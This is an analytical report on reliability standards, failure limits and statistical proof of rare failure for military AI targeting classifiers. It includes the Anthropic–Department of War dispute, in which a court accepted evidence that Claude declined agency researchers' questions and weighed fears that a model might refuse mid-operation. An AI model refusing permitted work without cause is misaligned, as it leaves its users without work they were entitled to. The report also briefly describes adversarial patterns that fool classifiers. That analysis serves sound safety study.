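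British policy requires more senior approval for projects with a higher assessed risk, much as American practice sends higher risks to higher offices. The strength of both is that a senior official must take responsibility for a dangerous system, and the weakness is that the official may decide to accept it. British policy also resembles the American software table in that its rules on operating conditions are lighter for digital systems than for robotic ones. The lighter rules are easiest to justify if the person who receives a digital system's information can tell when it is wrong.

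The ministry has published Part 1 of JSP 936, which contains the directive, but not Part 2, the guidance on how to apply it. Part 1 requires a project to assess its risks and obtain the right approval. Without Part 2, outsiders cannot see what guidance teams receive on a classifier that performs well in tests but has never faced a capable adversary.

### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty deals specifically with reliability or human control in autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva for years, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its 2023 report, which the participating states adopted by consensus, the group agreed that control over weapons is needed to comply with international humanitarian law. It also said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage, limit the duration, area and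 scale of its operation, and give operators suitable training and instructions. The first two measures in effect limit operating conditions, and they resemble the American rule that an attack must stay within the time and area that its commander intended.

The group has since worked on a fuller draft, which by May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase could satisfy both states that want a person to approve every attack and states that would accept supervision or limits set beforehand. That version set no maximum failure rate and included no test of whether human control works in practice. The group's mandate runs until the convention's review conference in November 2026, where governments will have to decide whether to turn the text into binding rules.

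## The argument for a separate limit on catastrophic failure

None of the standards and policies described so far sets a maximum rate of catastrophic failure. It is open to argument whether they should, because there is a simpler way to take disasters into account. Suppose the strike cell must choose between two classifiers. The first makes 40 errors in 1,000 vehicles, all of them confusions of tanks with armoured carriers. The second makes only 20, but one of those labels a full bus as an armoured carrier. Accuracy favours the second. To correct for this, the cell can give each type of error a cost and add up the expected harm,

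H = Σ pᵢcᵢ,

where pᵢ is the number of errors of type i per 1,000 vehicles and cᵢ is the cost of each. If the bus costs as much as 100 ordinary errors, H is 40 for the first classifier and 119 for the second, and the cell chooses the first.

Even if a defender of averages responds by raising the penalty for a disaster, good performance elsewhere can still outweigh any finite penalty. If the first classifier made 130 small errors instead of 40, the classifier that gets the bus wrong would have the better total.

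A separate limit prevents this trade, and it can be strict or absolute. A strict limit sets a low maximum for the chance of catastrophe. Greater everyday accuracy does not raise that maximum, but a system may be used once there is good evidence that its risk stays below it. An absolute limit forbids a use regardless of the evidence. It has to name something that a machine may never do, rather than set the maximum at zero, because every weapon and every soldier has some chance of killing the wrong person.

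### Irreversible harm

When a classifier confuses tanks with carriers, its developers can collect the errors and retrain the model. But if an error leads to an attack on a bus, retraining does nothing for the passengers. Releasing a product early and learning from its failures works well for much commercial software, but it depends on the failures being survivable. Weapons make the problem worse because, as Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a machine that kills when it functions correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

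But rejecting a system can cause irreversible harm, just as using it can. If a commander rejects a classifier that would have found the launcher, and the launcher then fires on a barracks, those deaths are as final as any the classifier might have caused. Irreversibility is a good reason to give deaths heavy weight and to demand evidence before use instead of gathering it afterwards. It therefore supports a strict limit, but it supports an absolute one only where the loss could be so large that no later correction would matter.

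### Flaws that every copy shares

Suppose 100 strike cells each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of approving a wrongful attack because of a wrong label. The expected number of cells that do so is one a year. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more cells fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If instead all the cells run the same model and the whole risk comes from one flaw that affects every cell at once, the expected number is still one a year, but there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that all 100 cells fail together.

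H is the same in both cases, and so is the probability that MIL-STD-882E requires, since it covers the life of a single item. An armed force could therefore assess each copy correctly and still miss the risk of a hundred wrongful attacks in one week. Adding a second copy as a check would not help, because it would repeat the error.

A single repair fixes a shared flaw in every copy of a model, whereas retraining a thousand analysts takes much longer. People also make errors together when they have had the same training or read the same faulty intelligence report. The important number is how many attacks take place between the first error and its discovery. An armed force can reduce that number by introducing a model in a few units first or by using different models in different places. These are ways of meeting a strict limit set for the whole fleet, and the argument does not require a ban.

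### Opponents who look for the weak case

Calculating the sum H also requires knowing how often each error will occur, which nobody knows when there is an opponent. Suppose a pattern that always makes the classifier label a vehicle as a bus appears on 1 in 100,000 vehicles in the test set, adding a thousandth of a percentage point to the measured error rate. An enemy who discovers the pattern and paints it on every tank raises the error rate for tanks to 100 per cent.

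Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment by Uesato and colleagues that illustrates the difference. The researchers trained a learning agent against disturbances chosen to make it fail, rather than random ones, and found failures that random testing would have been extremely unlikely to reveal. Williams and Yampolskiy also recount Ilyas and colleagues' explanation for why image classifiers are so easy to fool. The classifiers rely partly on features that people cannot see but that help predict the right label. Developers can train a model to ignore these features, but it loses some accuracy. If that holds for the vehicle classifier, its makers have to choose between better average performance and better worst-case performance, and an accuracy target alone would push them towards the first.

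Enemy deception is the strongest technical reason for a separate limit, because giving disasters a heavier penalty cannot make up for not knowing how likely they are. It supports a strict limit that testers apply to the worst cases they can find. Where nobody can put any bound on the worst case, it also supports banning the system until someone can. However, decoys and camouflage fool people too, and an enemy needs some knowledge of the model to deceive it. Mistaking a tank for a bus also means a missed target, which may or may not lead to deaths.

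### Escalation between states

Most wrong labels do no further harm once somebody corrects them. A false warning of attack can keep doing harm after it is corrected if another state has already reacted to the response. One side raises its alert level, the other sees this and raises its own, and each now has real evidence of hostile preparations. A false report about a Chinese ship, covered later with the incident investigations, is an example of this danger. The harm from such an error depends on another government's decisions, so the engineers who set cᵢ have no sound way to estimate it.

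Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part quickly affects the others. Two armed forces that watch each other with automated sensors fit this description fairly well, which is a reason to expect accidents.

High reliability theory is the main reply. Some organisations have run dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents, and the theory attributes their success to putting safety first, redundancy, constant training and letting people close to the problem make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories. An accident that is inevitable in the long run may not matter in practice if the long run is much longer than the system's working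 life. But safe habits decay as a good record makes staff complacent and daily practice moves away from written procedure. If that happens in the strike cell, the miss fraction, m, will rise as the classifier improves, because staff who rarely see an error stop looking for one. A shared safety culture also cannot cover both halves of the coupled system, because a rival state is outside the organisation.

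The risk of escalation comes closest to justifying an absolute limit, though a narrow one. If a machine could launch a major retaliatory strike based on a warning alone, the possible loss would have no clear upper bound, and saving a few minutes could hardly justify that risk. The limit would apply to the launch but still allow machine learning in the warning system, since missing an attack would also be catastrophic.

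### Precautions in each attack

The law of war adds a reason that does not depend on probabilities. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The duty applies to each attack, so an officer who skips an available check on the bus cannot justify this by pointing to 999 earlier targets that were correct.

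So the law does not allow good average results to excuse carelessness in a particular case. To that extent the limit is absolute, but it applies to the attackers' conduct. An officer who takes every feasible precaution and still hits a bus has not necessarily broken the law. If a classifier identifies vehicles better than people do, using it may be one of those precautions. The law therefore gives little support to a fixed ceiling on error rates, and it does not clearly prohibit machines that meet the standard of care.

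### The comparison with people

The alternative to a flawed classifier is usually an analyst at the end of a twelve-hour shift or a frightened soldier with a few seconds to decide. Suppose the cell's staff wrongly approve 12 civilian vehicles in every 1,000 they examine when working alone, but 5 with the classifier. A commander who rejects the classifier because it sometimes mistakes a bus for a carrier accepts seven more wrongful approvals per 1,000 vehicles. The best argument against an absolute limit on machine errors is that it would require the commander to do this.

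The argument is weaker against a strict limit, because regulators can set that limit at or below the human rate. It also needs more than a comparison of two average error rates. The people and the machine have to be tested on the same vehicles, in the same haze and under the same time pressure, and harmless errors have to be counted separately from lethal ones. The comparison also has to account for the fact that a model used in 100 cells can make the same mistake in all of them at once, which a single analyst cannot do.

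Greater speed can also increase the total number of errors. If the classifier lets the cell process 5,000 vehicles in the time it used to take for 1,000, wrongful approvals rise from 12 to 25 although the error rate has more than halved. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, to help generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A faster campaign may end sooner and save lives that way, so a higher count of errors does not by itself show that the faster system is worse, but comparing error rates alone leaves out the number of attacks.

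### When stopping is itself a failure

One way to enforce a limit is a fail-stop design, in which a classifier withholds its label when it cannot be trusted on a picture. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach suits many civilian systems but often fails in defence, where "inaction can itself be a mission failure". Their white paper, from the Munich research institute fortiss, examines what civilian engineering methods still need before armed forces can rely on them.

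The paper deals throughout with the problem that armed forces buy platforms that last for decades, while the software and AI models on them have to change within days or even hours. In its example, a system certified in 2025 will need to carry models trained on data from 2040 without complete re-certification. The paper proposes a continuous cycle of design, simulation, deployment and monitoring, in which engineers re-examine only the parts of the safety argument that each change affects. This is easier for conventional software than for a learned model, because retraining can change a classifier's answers on vehicles that had nothing to do with the update.

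When something goes wrong during a mission, Sofia and colleagues want the system to be able to continue in a degraded state and to adjust how much risk it accepts while it runs. If the link to the operator fails, the system should fall back on behaviour that its designers specified in advance, cautious by default, and return control as soon as the link or the system's confidence recovers. It should also be able to abort a mission by itself.

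Designers can avoid much of the conflict between stopping and continuing by treating each function separately. A drone that loses its link can keep flying while its weapon stays locked, which makes it fail-operational in flight and fail-stop in attack. A ship under missile attack is a harder case. The crew may die if a defensive gun stops, so an absolute rule in favour of stopping would be a mistake there.

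The proposal to adjust risk during a mission needs more scrutiny than the white paper gives it. Software that raised its own threshold during the mission would make part of the decision that MIL-STD-882E leaves to a named official, unless that official had approved the whole range of thresholds beforehand. Sofia and colleagues also state that international humanitarian law requires meaningful human control over the use of force, but they cite no rule for this.

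The civilian evidence in the paper is more solid than the military evidence. OpenSBT, one of fortiss's tools, automatically searches for driving situations in which a vehicle's software fails. Researchers validated it on automatic emergency braking in two simulators, working with the car-parts manufacturer DENSO. Sofia and colleagues suggest using the same search on a drone's navigation or target identification, with jamming or spoofing in place of braking distance. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses an opponent would exploit, but it remains a suggestion from an institute with an interest in promoting its own tools. Their schedule has adversarial testing in place by 2027 and trials under realistic operational conditions in 2029 and 2030.

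### The Pentagon's case for speed

American policy sets a much shorter schedule. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, often called the AI Acceleration Strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its chief AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its users intend.

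The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any non-statutory requirement. In a speech about the strategy, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are departmental documents, so on a plain reading the board could waive their requirements, although the memorandum names neither. The board could not waive duties that Congress has imposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists two such duties. The department must notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and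 it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, must establish the board. Under Directive 3000.09, his office also oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. One official is therefore responsible for both the limits and the removal of obstacles to speed.

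Hegseth's argument is a serious one. If an enemy has better targeting software, soldiers die while ours is being tested. But he gives no estimate of either risk, and he weighs delay and catastrophe on the same scale, which a separate limit is meant to prevent. The unclassified text requires metrics for speed of deployment, cycle time, use and mission impact, but none specifically for errors. He also praises "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement", which is good advice for a planning tool but much worse advice for software that chooses whom to attack.

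Kane and Chaudhry think the removal of many barriers is long overdue, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They also argue against haste on practical grounds, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. They report that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. In May it had increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. More suppliers might reduce the danger of a flaw shared by every unit, but each new model also needs testing.

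### Anthropic's refusal

The strategy also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not accept this for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its objection to the first is mainly about civil liberties. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives reliability as the main reason for the second objection. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote on 26 February that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained professional troops. He offered joint research to improve reliability, but by his account the department did not accept.

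This limit is strict but not absolute. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, and he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. His objection would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough and had proper oversight. But he did not say what error rate would be reliable enough, so the department could not have known what it would have to prove. He also gave no figures for his comparison with trained troops.

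The refusal covers only weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely". It did not stop Claude from helping to select targets in Iran, where an officer's approval was supposed to catch the model's errors. Anthropic thus drew its line in roughly the same place as the military standards and relied on the same assumption about people. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 challenged that assumption, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

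The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He said this would stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him more fully, as referring to autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That wording does not exclude weapons that attack by themselves while a person watches, which Directive 3000.09 also classes as autonomous. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about whether a supplier may set the limit than about the weapons.

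### The dispute in court

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, with different outcomes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the first designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the court found the government had breached the statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements.

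On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation is broader and, on the majority's reading, does not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted evidence about both the model and the company. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had described a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. In his statement, however, Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to particular operations. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

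Anthropic therefore feared a model that attacks when it should not, while the department feared one that stops when it is needed. In a brief for the government, summarised in its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even without intent to sabotage. That is a fair concern about any single supplier. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials replied that companies cannot keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

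Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the judges to grant the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have ruled by 20 November. The department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

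Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider restriction than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities".

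## What calculation says about proving that failure is rare

A strict limit on catastrophic failure is useful only if someone can show that a system stays below it. The most direct evidence is a long test without a failure, and a short calculation gives how long the test must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the strike cell's classifier has an unknown chance q of giving a civilian vehicle a military label. Testers show it n pictures of civilian vehicles, and it labels every one correctly. If the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − q)^n. By convention, the testers reject any value of q that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

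(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

After n independent and representative trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of one in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers need nearly 60 per cent more trials to reach the same bound.

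A good system can also easily fail the test. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of classifying 3 million pictures without a mistake. It would need a true error rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

Military targets can be even stricter. For the drone described earlier, the "remote" level of MIL-STD-882E meant fewer than about 2 wrongful deaths in 100 million labels, and showing that would take about 150 million trials without a failure. Only relevant trials count, so if one vehicle in 100 is a bus, testers who want 3,000 buses have to film about 300,000 vehicles.

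### How defence breaks the assumptions

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, that the system stays the same, and that the testers recognise every failure, but all four assumptions are doubtful in military use.

Test trials are often not independent because they resemble one another. If a drone films 30 buses and the testers take 100 frames of each, they have 3,000 pictures. But a classifier that gets one frame of a bus right will usually get the next one right too, so the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. Thirty trials without a failure support an upper bound of only one in ten on the failure rate.

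The bound on the failure rate applies only while the mix of pictures the system sees in service matches the mix in the test. An enemy can change the mix in service, so the failure rate may rise over time as the enemy learns more about the system.

Updating a model restarts the count of failure-free trials, because the earlier trials tested the old model. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that small changes to training data, model parameters or configuration can have very large effects on behaviour. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 would accordingly require any re-evaluation to repeat the original verification and validation. It also recommends checking a network again when it is moved to hardware with different numerical accuracy. The Pentagon allows 30 days for fielding new commercial models. Completing 3 million trials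 in that time would require 100,000 a day, or more than one a second around the clock.

Testers need correct labels to recognise failures. If the people who label the test pictures make one mistake in 1,000, a set of 3 million contains 3,000 wrong labels. Testers can re-examine the pictures on which the classifier and the label disagree, but they will not notice an error when the classifier makes the same mistake as the labeller.

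### The papers of 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered life-critical software with target failure rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion. They concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish such rates because they would require far too much testing. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers running in parallel about 34 years.

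Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling number of failures as programmers fix faults, but they also need excessive testing to support such low rates. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million runs. Testers could then run about 3,000 trials on each version instead of 3 million on the pair. But the failures may not be independent, because two teams may misread the same requirement or mishandle the same difficult input. Testers would still need to run the 3 million trials to confirm that the versions fail together only once in a million runs.

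Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that dependability requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating the required level than reaching it. A program may well meet a target of one in a billion even though nobody can prove it beforehand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that such requirements for some safety-critical systems had prompted the 1993 paper.

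Later work did not overturn the result. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still thought it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a program goes into operation. IEC 61508 is the main international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, even though another part recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

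### Other kinds of evidence

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have the record of an earlier model or know that the developers worked carefully, and Bayes' rule combines such prior evidence with a test. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the classifier has no dangerous flaw, and believe that a flaw would show up in one picture in 1,000. A flawed classifier would then pass 3,000 trials about 5 per cent of the time. After a clean test, the chance of a flaw falls from 10 per cent to

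(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0055,

or roughly half a per cent. But if the flaw would show up only once in 100,000 pictures, a flawed classifier would pass the same test 97 per cent of the time, and the chance of a flaw falls only from 10 to 9.7 per cent. For rare failures, then, nearly all the confidence comes from the engineers' initial belief. That belief is difficult to justify for a model whose behaviour nobody can read from its code.

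Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, was more hopeful about conventional programs. He combined safety criteria, risk analysis, reliability predictions and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that the predictions can increase trust in software such as the Space Shuttle's flight programs. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, since increased trust is a weaker claim than a demonstrated failure rate of one in a billion.

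Simulation makes trials easy to run and can direct them towards rare events. One technique in the ISO/IEC draft is multilevel splitting, which approaches a failure in stages. Suppose one random disturbance in a million makes the classifier mislabel a certain picture. The software generates 1,000 disturbances, keeps the 10% that bring the classifier closest to a wrong label, generates 1,000 more like those, and repeats the process. Six such stages reach an event with a probability of (1/10)^6 after about 6,000 trials instead of millions. The estimate depends on the simulator. If simulated haze differs from real haze, a simulated rate of one in a million may be far from the true one. The draft classes these statistical methods as unsound, meaning that they offer no guarantee, although they can find counterexamples.

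A formal proof could replace trials for the property it covers. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, cautioned that such proofs are tractable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, designed for proof by using only techniques that mathematics can describe completely. They gave up more powerful or flexible algorithms that engineers can analyse only by simulation and testing.

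A deep neural network is that kind of flexible algorithm. Researchers can prove that certain tiny changes to the pixels will not alter a small network's output, but the National Academies judge these methods orders of magnitude behind current perception models. A change in the weather is also hard to express as a simple change to pixels, so these proofs may not cover the conditions that matter.

Learning theory offers another kind of guarantee, a limit on how much worse a model can perform in use than on its training data. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) calculated what one such guarantee would require in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a French white paper with contributors from Airbus, Thales and the defence procurement agency. For a deep network of plausible complexity, keeping the difference to no more than 1 in 100,000 would take around 10^15 training examples. Labelling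 them at one a second would take about 32 million years. Delseny and colleagues consider the approach theoretically correct but intractable in practice, though tighter bounds exist for some cases.

Limiting the use of a system is the most practical reply. If all values of q seem equally likely at the start, the chance that the next N trials are clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

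After 3,000 clean trials, there is a 99 per cent chance that the next 30 will all be clean, but only about a 50 per cent chance that the next 3,000 will be. An armed force could therefore begin with a few dozen uses in familiar conditions, add them to the record and expand slowly. This fits Littlewood's view in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Expanding this way works only if somebody checks the outcome of each use. An unexamined strike does not count as a clean trial, because the cell may never learn that the "armoured carrier" was a bus.

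### From a safety target to a target for the model

Safety engineers set targets for whole systems, while developers of learned models usually count errors on single pictures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, connects the two. His example is an aircraft emergency braking system. As the aircraft taxis, a camera films the ground ahead and a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs, so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The derivation has four steps:

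1. **Severity.** Pilots look for the signs themselves, so the warning is an additional safeguard. The safety assessment therefore rates its failure as minor, for which civil aviation allows one failure in 1,000 flight hours.
2. **Allocation.** Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of components combine into a failure of the system, and divide the allowance among the components. The sign detector may fail on 4 flights in 10,000. Assuming two signs and four hours per flight, Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
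3. **Confirmation.** The detector examines 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches a sign. It confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, and fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
4. **Target per picture.** If the network misses the sign in any one picture with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failing to confirm it is

P = Σ C(12, k) p^k (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k from 7 to 12,

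where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives a P of about 5 in 100,000. A limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations has become a limit of one missed picture in ten.

Testers can check that figure with far fewer pictures than they would expect from the earlier calculations. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. To keep the chance of an error larger than 0.012 to at most one in 1,000, he needs 26,393 independent pictures.

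The generous target depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. If fog hides the sign on one approach in ten, the network may miss it in all 12 pictures on that approach and in none on the others. It still misses only 10 per cent of pictures, but it fails to confirm 10 per cent of the signs, about 2,000 times as many as the formula predicts. If misses were independent, even a network that missed 2 per cent of pictures would fail to confirm only about one sign in a billion, which is not a believable rate for a camera in real use.

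Pai acknowledges that successive pictures are not independent. He assumes independence to set the requirements, then asks testers to verify them all, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000, on realistic, correlated data. By the rule of three, demonstrating that limit directly would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. The derivation gives developers a clear goal for the model, but the whole system still has to be tested.

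Pai also argues that the requirements describe a tolerable worst case, because random failure lies between perfect detection and consistent failure. The foggy runway is a counterexample, since a network can meet the requirement for single pictures and still fail consistently whenever there is fog. The result also depends on the formula. An earlier assessment of the same system used a different distribution and allowed the network to miss 19 per cent of pictures, with five detections enough for confirmation. By Pai's formula, that would produce about twice as many missed signs as the limit permits. His own targets leave out false alarms and wrong classifications, which he says makes them too optimistic.

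For future work, Pai proposes dividing the model's permitted error into two parts:

R = R_r + R_g.

R_r covers failures of robustness, which come from disturbed or abnormal inputs, and R_g covers failures of generalisation, which are errors on new but otherwise normal inputs. Of a permitted 12.4 per cent, developers might allot 4 points to haze, glare and damaged images, and 8.4 to ordinary pictures. The split would stop a good score in clear weather from hiding a poor one in haze. Pai would perhaps measure R_r by how often abnormal inputs that cause failures occur. That is reasonable for fog on a runway, but the strike cell's enemy decides how many tanks carry the deceptive pattern on their roofs.

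His first step matters most for human control. The target is lenient partly because a pilot is also watching, but the derivation does not include a figure for how often pilots overlook a sign. Civil aviation therefore makes the same kind of allowance for human oversight as the military software table, again without a measured value of m.

### The gap between two kinds of engineering

The National Academies compare error rates on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with the standards for safety-critical software. An error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet counts as excellent, whereas the software standards provide for failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is somewhat loose, because an error on one picture need not make the system fail, as Pai's 12 pictures show. But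 a designer who relies on several pictures, sensors or people to close the gap has to show that they do not all fail together.

The committee makes a stronger argument about rare cases. Training usually minimises average error, so it can sacrifice accuracy on unusual inputs to improve it on common ones. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. They want developers to divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and have a separate team collect the test data.

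For the strike cell, buses in haze would become a scenario with its own target. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each of 50 scenarios would take about 150,000 trials without a failure. Even then, some assumptions would remain untested. Engineers can check whether a detector of unfamiliar objects flags the examples they held back, but they cannot know before deployment whether those examples resemble the unfamiliar objects it will encounter.

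The report's most important finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and that the two communities have little contact with each other. To the committee, machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, while safety engineers are sceptical of learned models, and some of their standards explicitly forbid certain uses. The committee also notes that researchers are still trying to model how far a system's safety depends on its human operator.

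### What a human check is worth

Harmful errors pass the human check at rate p × m, where p is the model's error rate, so a system target of t allows the model a rate of up to

p = t / m.

Fewer errors by the model mean a longer test, and the rule of three gives the number of clean trials as 3/p, or 3m/t. The following figures use an invented target of one uncaught error in a million decisions:

| Fraction missed, m | Permitted error rate of the model | Clean trials needed to show it |
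|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.25 | 4 in a million | 750,000 |
| 0.6 | about 1.7 in a million | 1.8 million |
| 1 (no check) | 1 in a million | 3 million |

A very good check lowers the demand on the model tenfold, while a poor one lowers it by less than half. If the designers assume m is 0.1 and approve a model that errs once in 100,000 decisions, but m is actually 0.6, six harmful errors per million decisions get through instead of one.

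Measuring m also takes data. If the cell's staff examine 29 of the machine's errors and catch them all, the 95 per cent upper bound on m is about 0.1. Showing that m is below 0.01 takes about 300 errors, all caught. If the model errs only once in 100,000 vehicles, the staff would have to examine almost 3 million vehicles to find 29 errors, so in practice testers have to plant them. The planted errors must resemble the model's real mistakes, and staff who see more errors than usual may watch more closely. If the bounds on p and m each hold with 95 per cent confidence, the bound on their product is guaranteed to hold with only 90 per cent confidence.

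### When people and machine fail on the same pictures

Testers must measure m on the errors that the machine makes, since a person's average accuracy can be very misleading. For example, suppose an analyst checks a classifier's labels for 10,000 vehicles, 9,000 in clear pictures and 1,000 in hazy ones. The analyst would miss a wrong label on 2 per cent of the clear pictures and 40 per cent of the hazy ones, an average of 5.8 per cent over all the pictures. But the classifier makes 10 errors on the clear pictures and 90 on the hazy ones. The analyst would be expected to miss 0.2 errors on the clear pictures and 36 on the hazy ones, so m is about 0.36, more than six times the average.

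In general, if p and m vary from picture to picture,

average of (p × m) = (average p) × (average m) + covariance of p and m.

The covariance is positive when the same pictures are hard for both, as with haze. Butler and Finelli saw the same problem in separately written programs. The covariance is likely to be smaller if the analyst has a separate source, such as a second camera angle or a radio intercept. Multiplying the failure rates of two checks gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently, and someone has to test that assumption.

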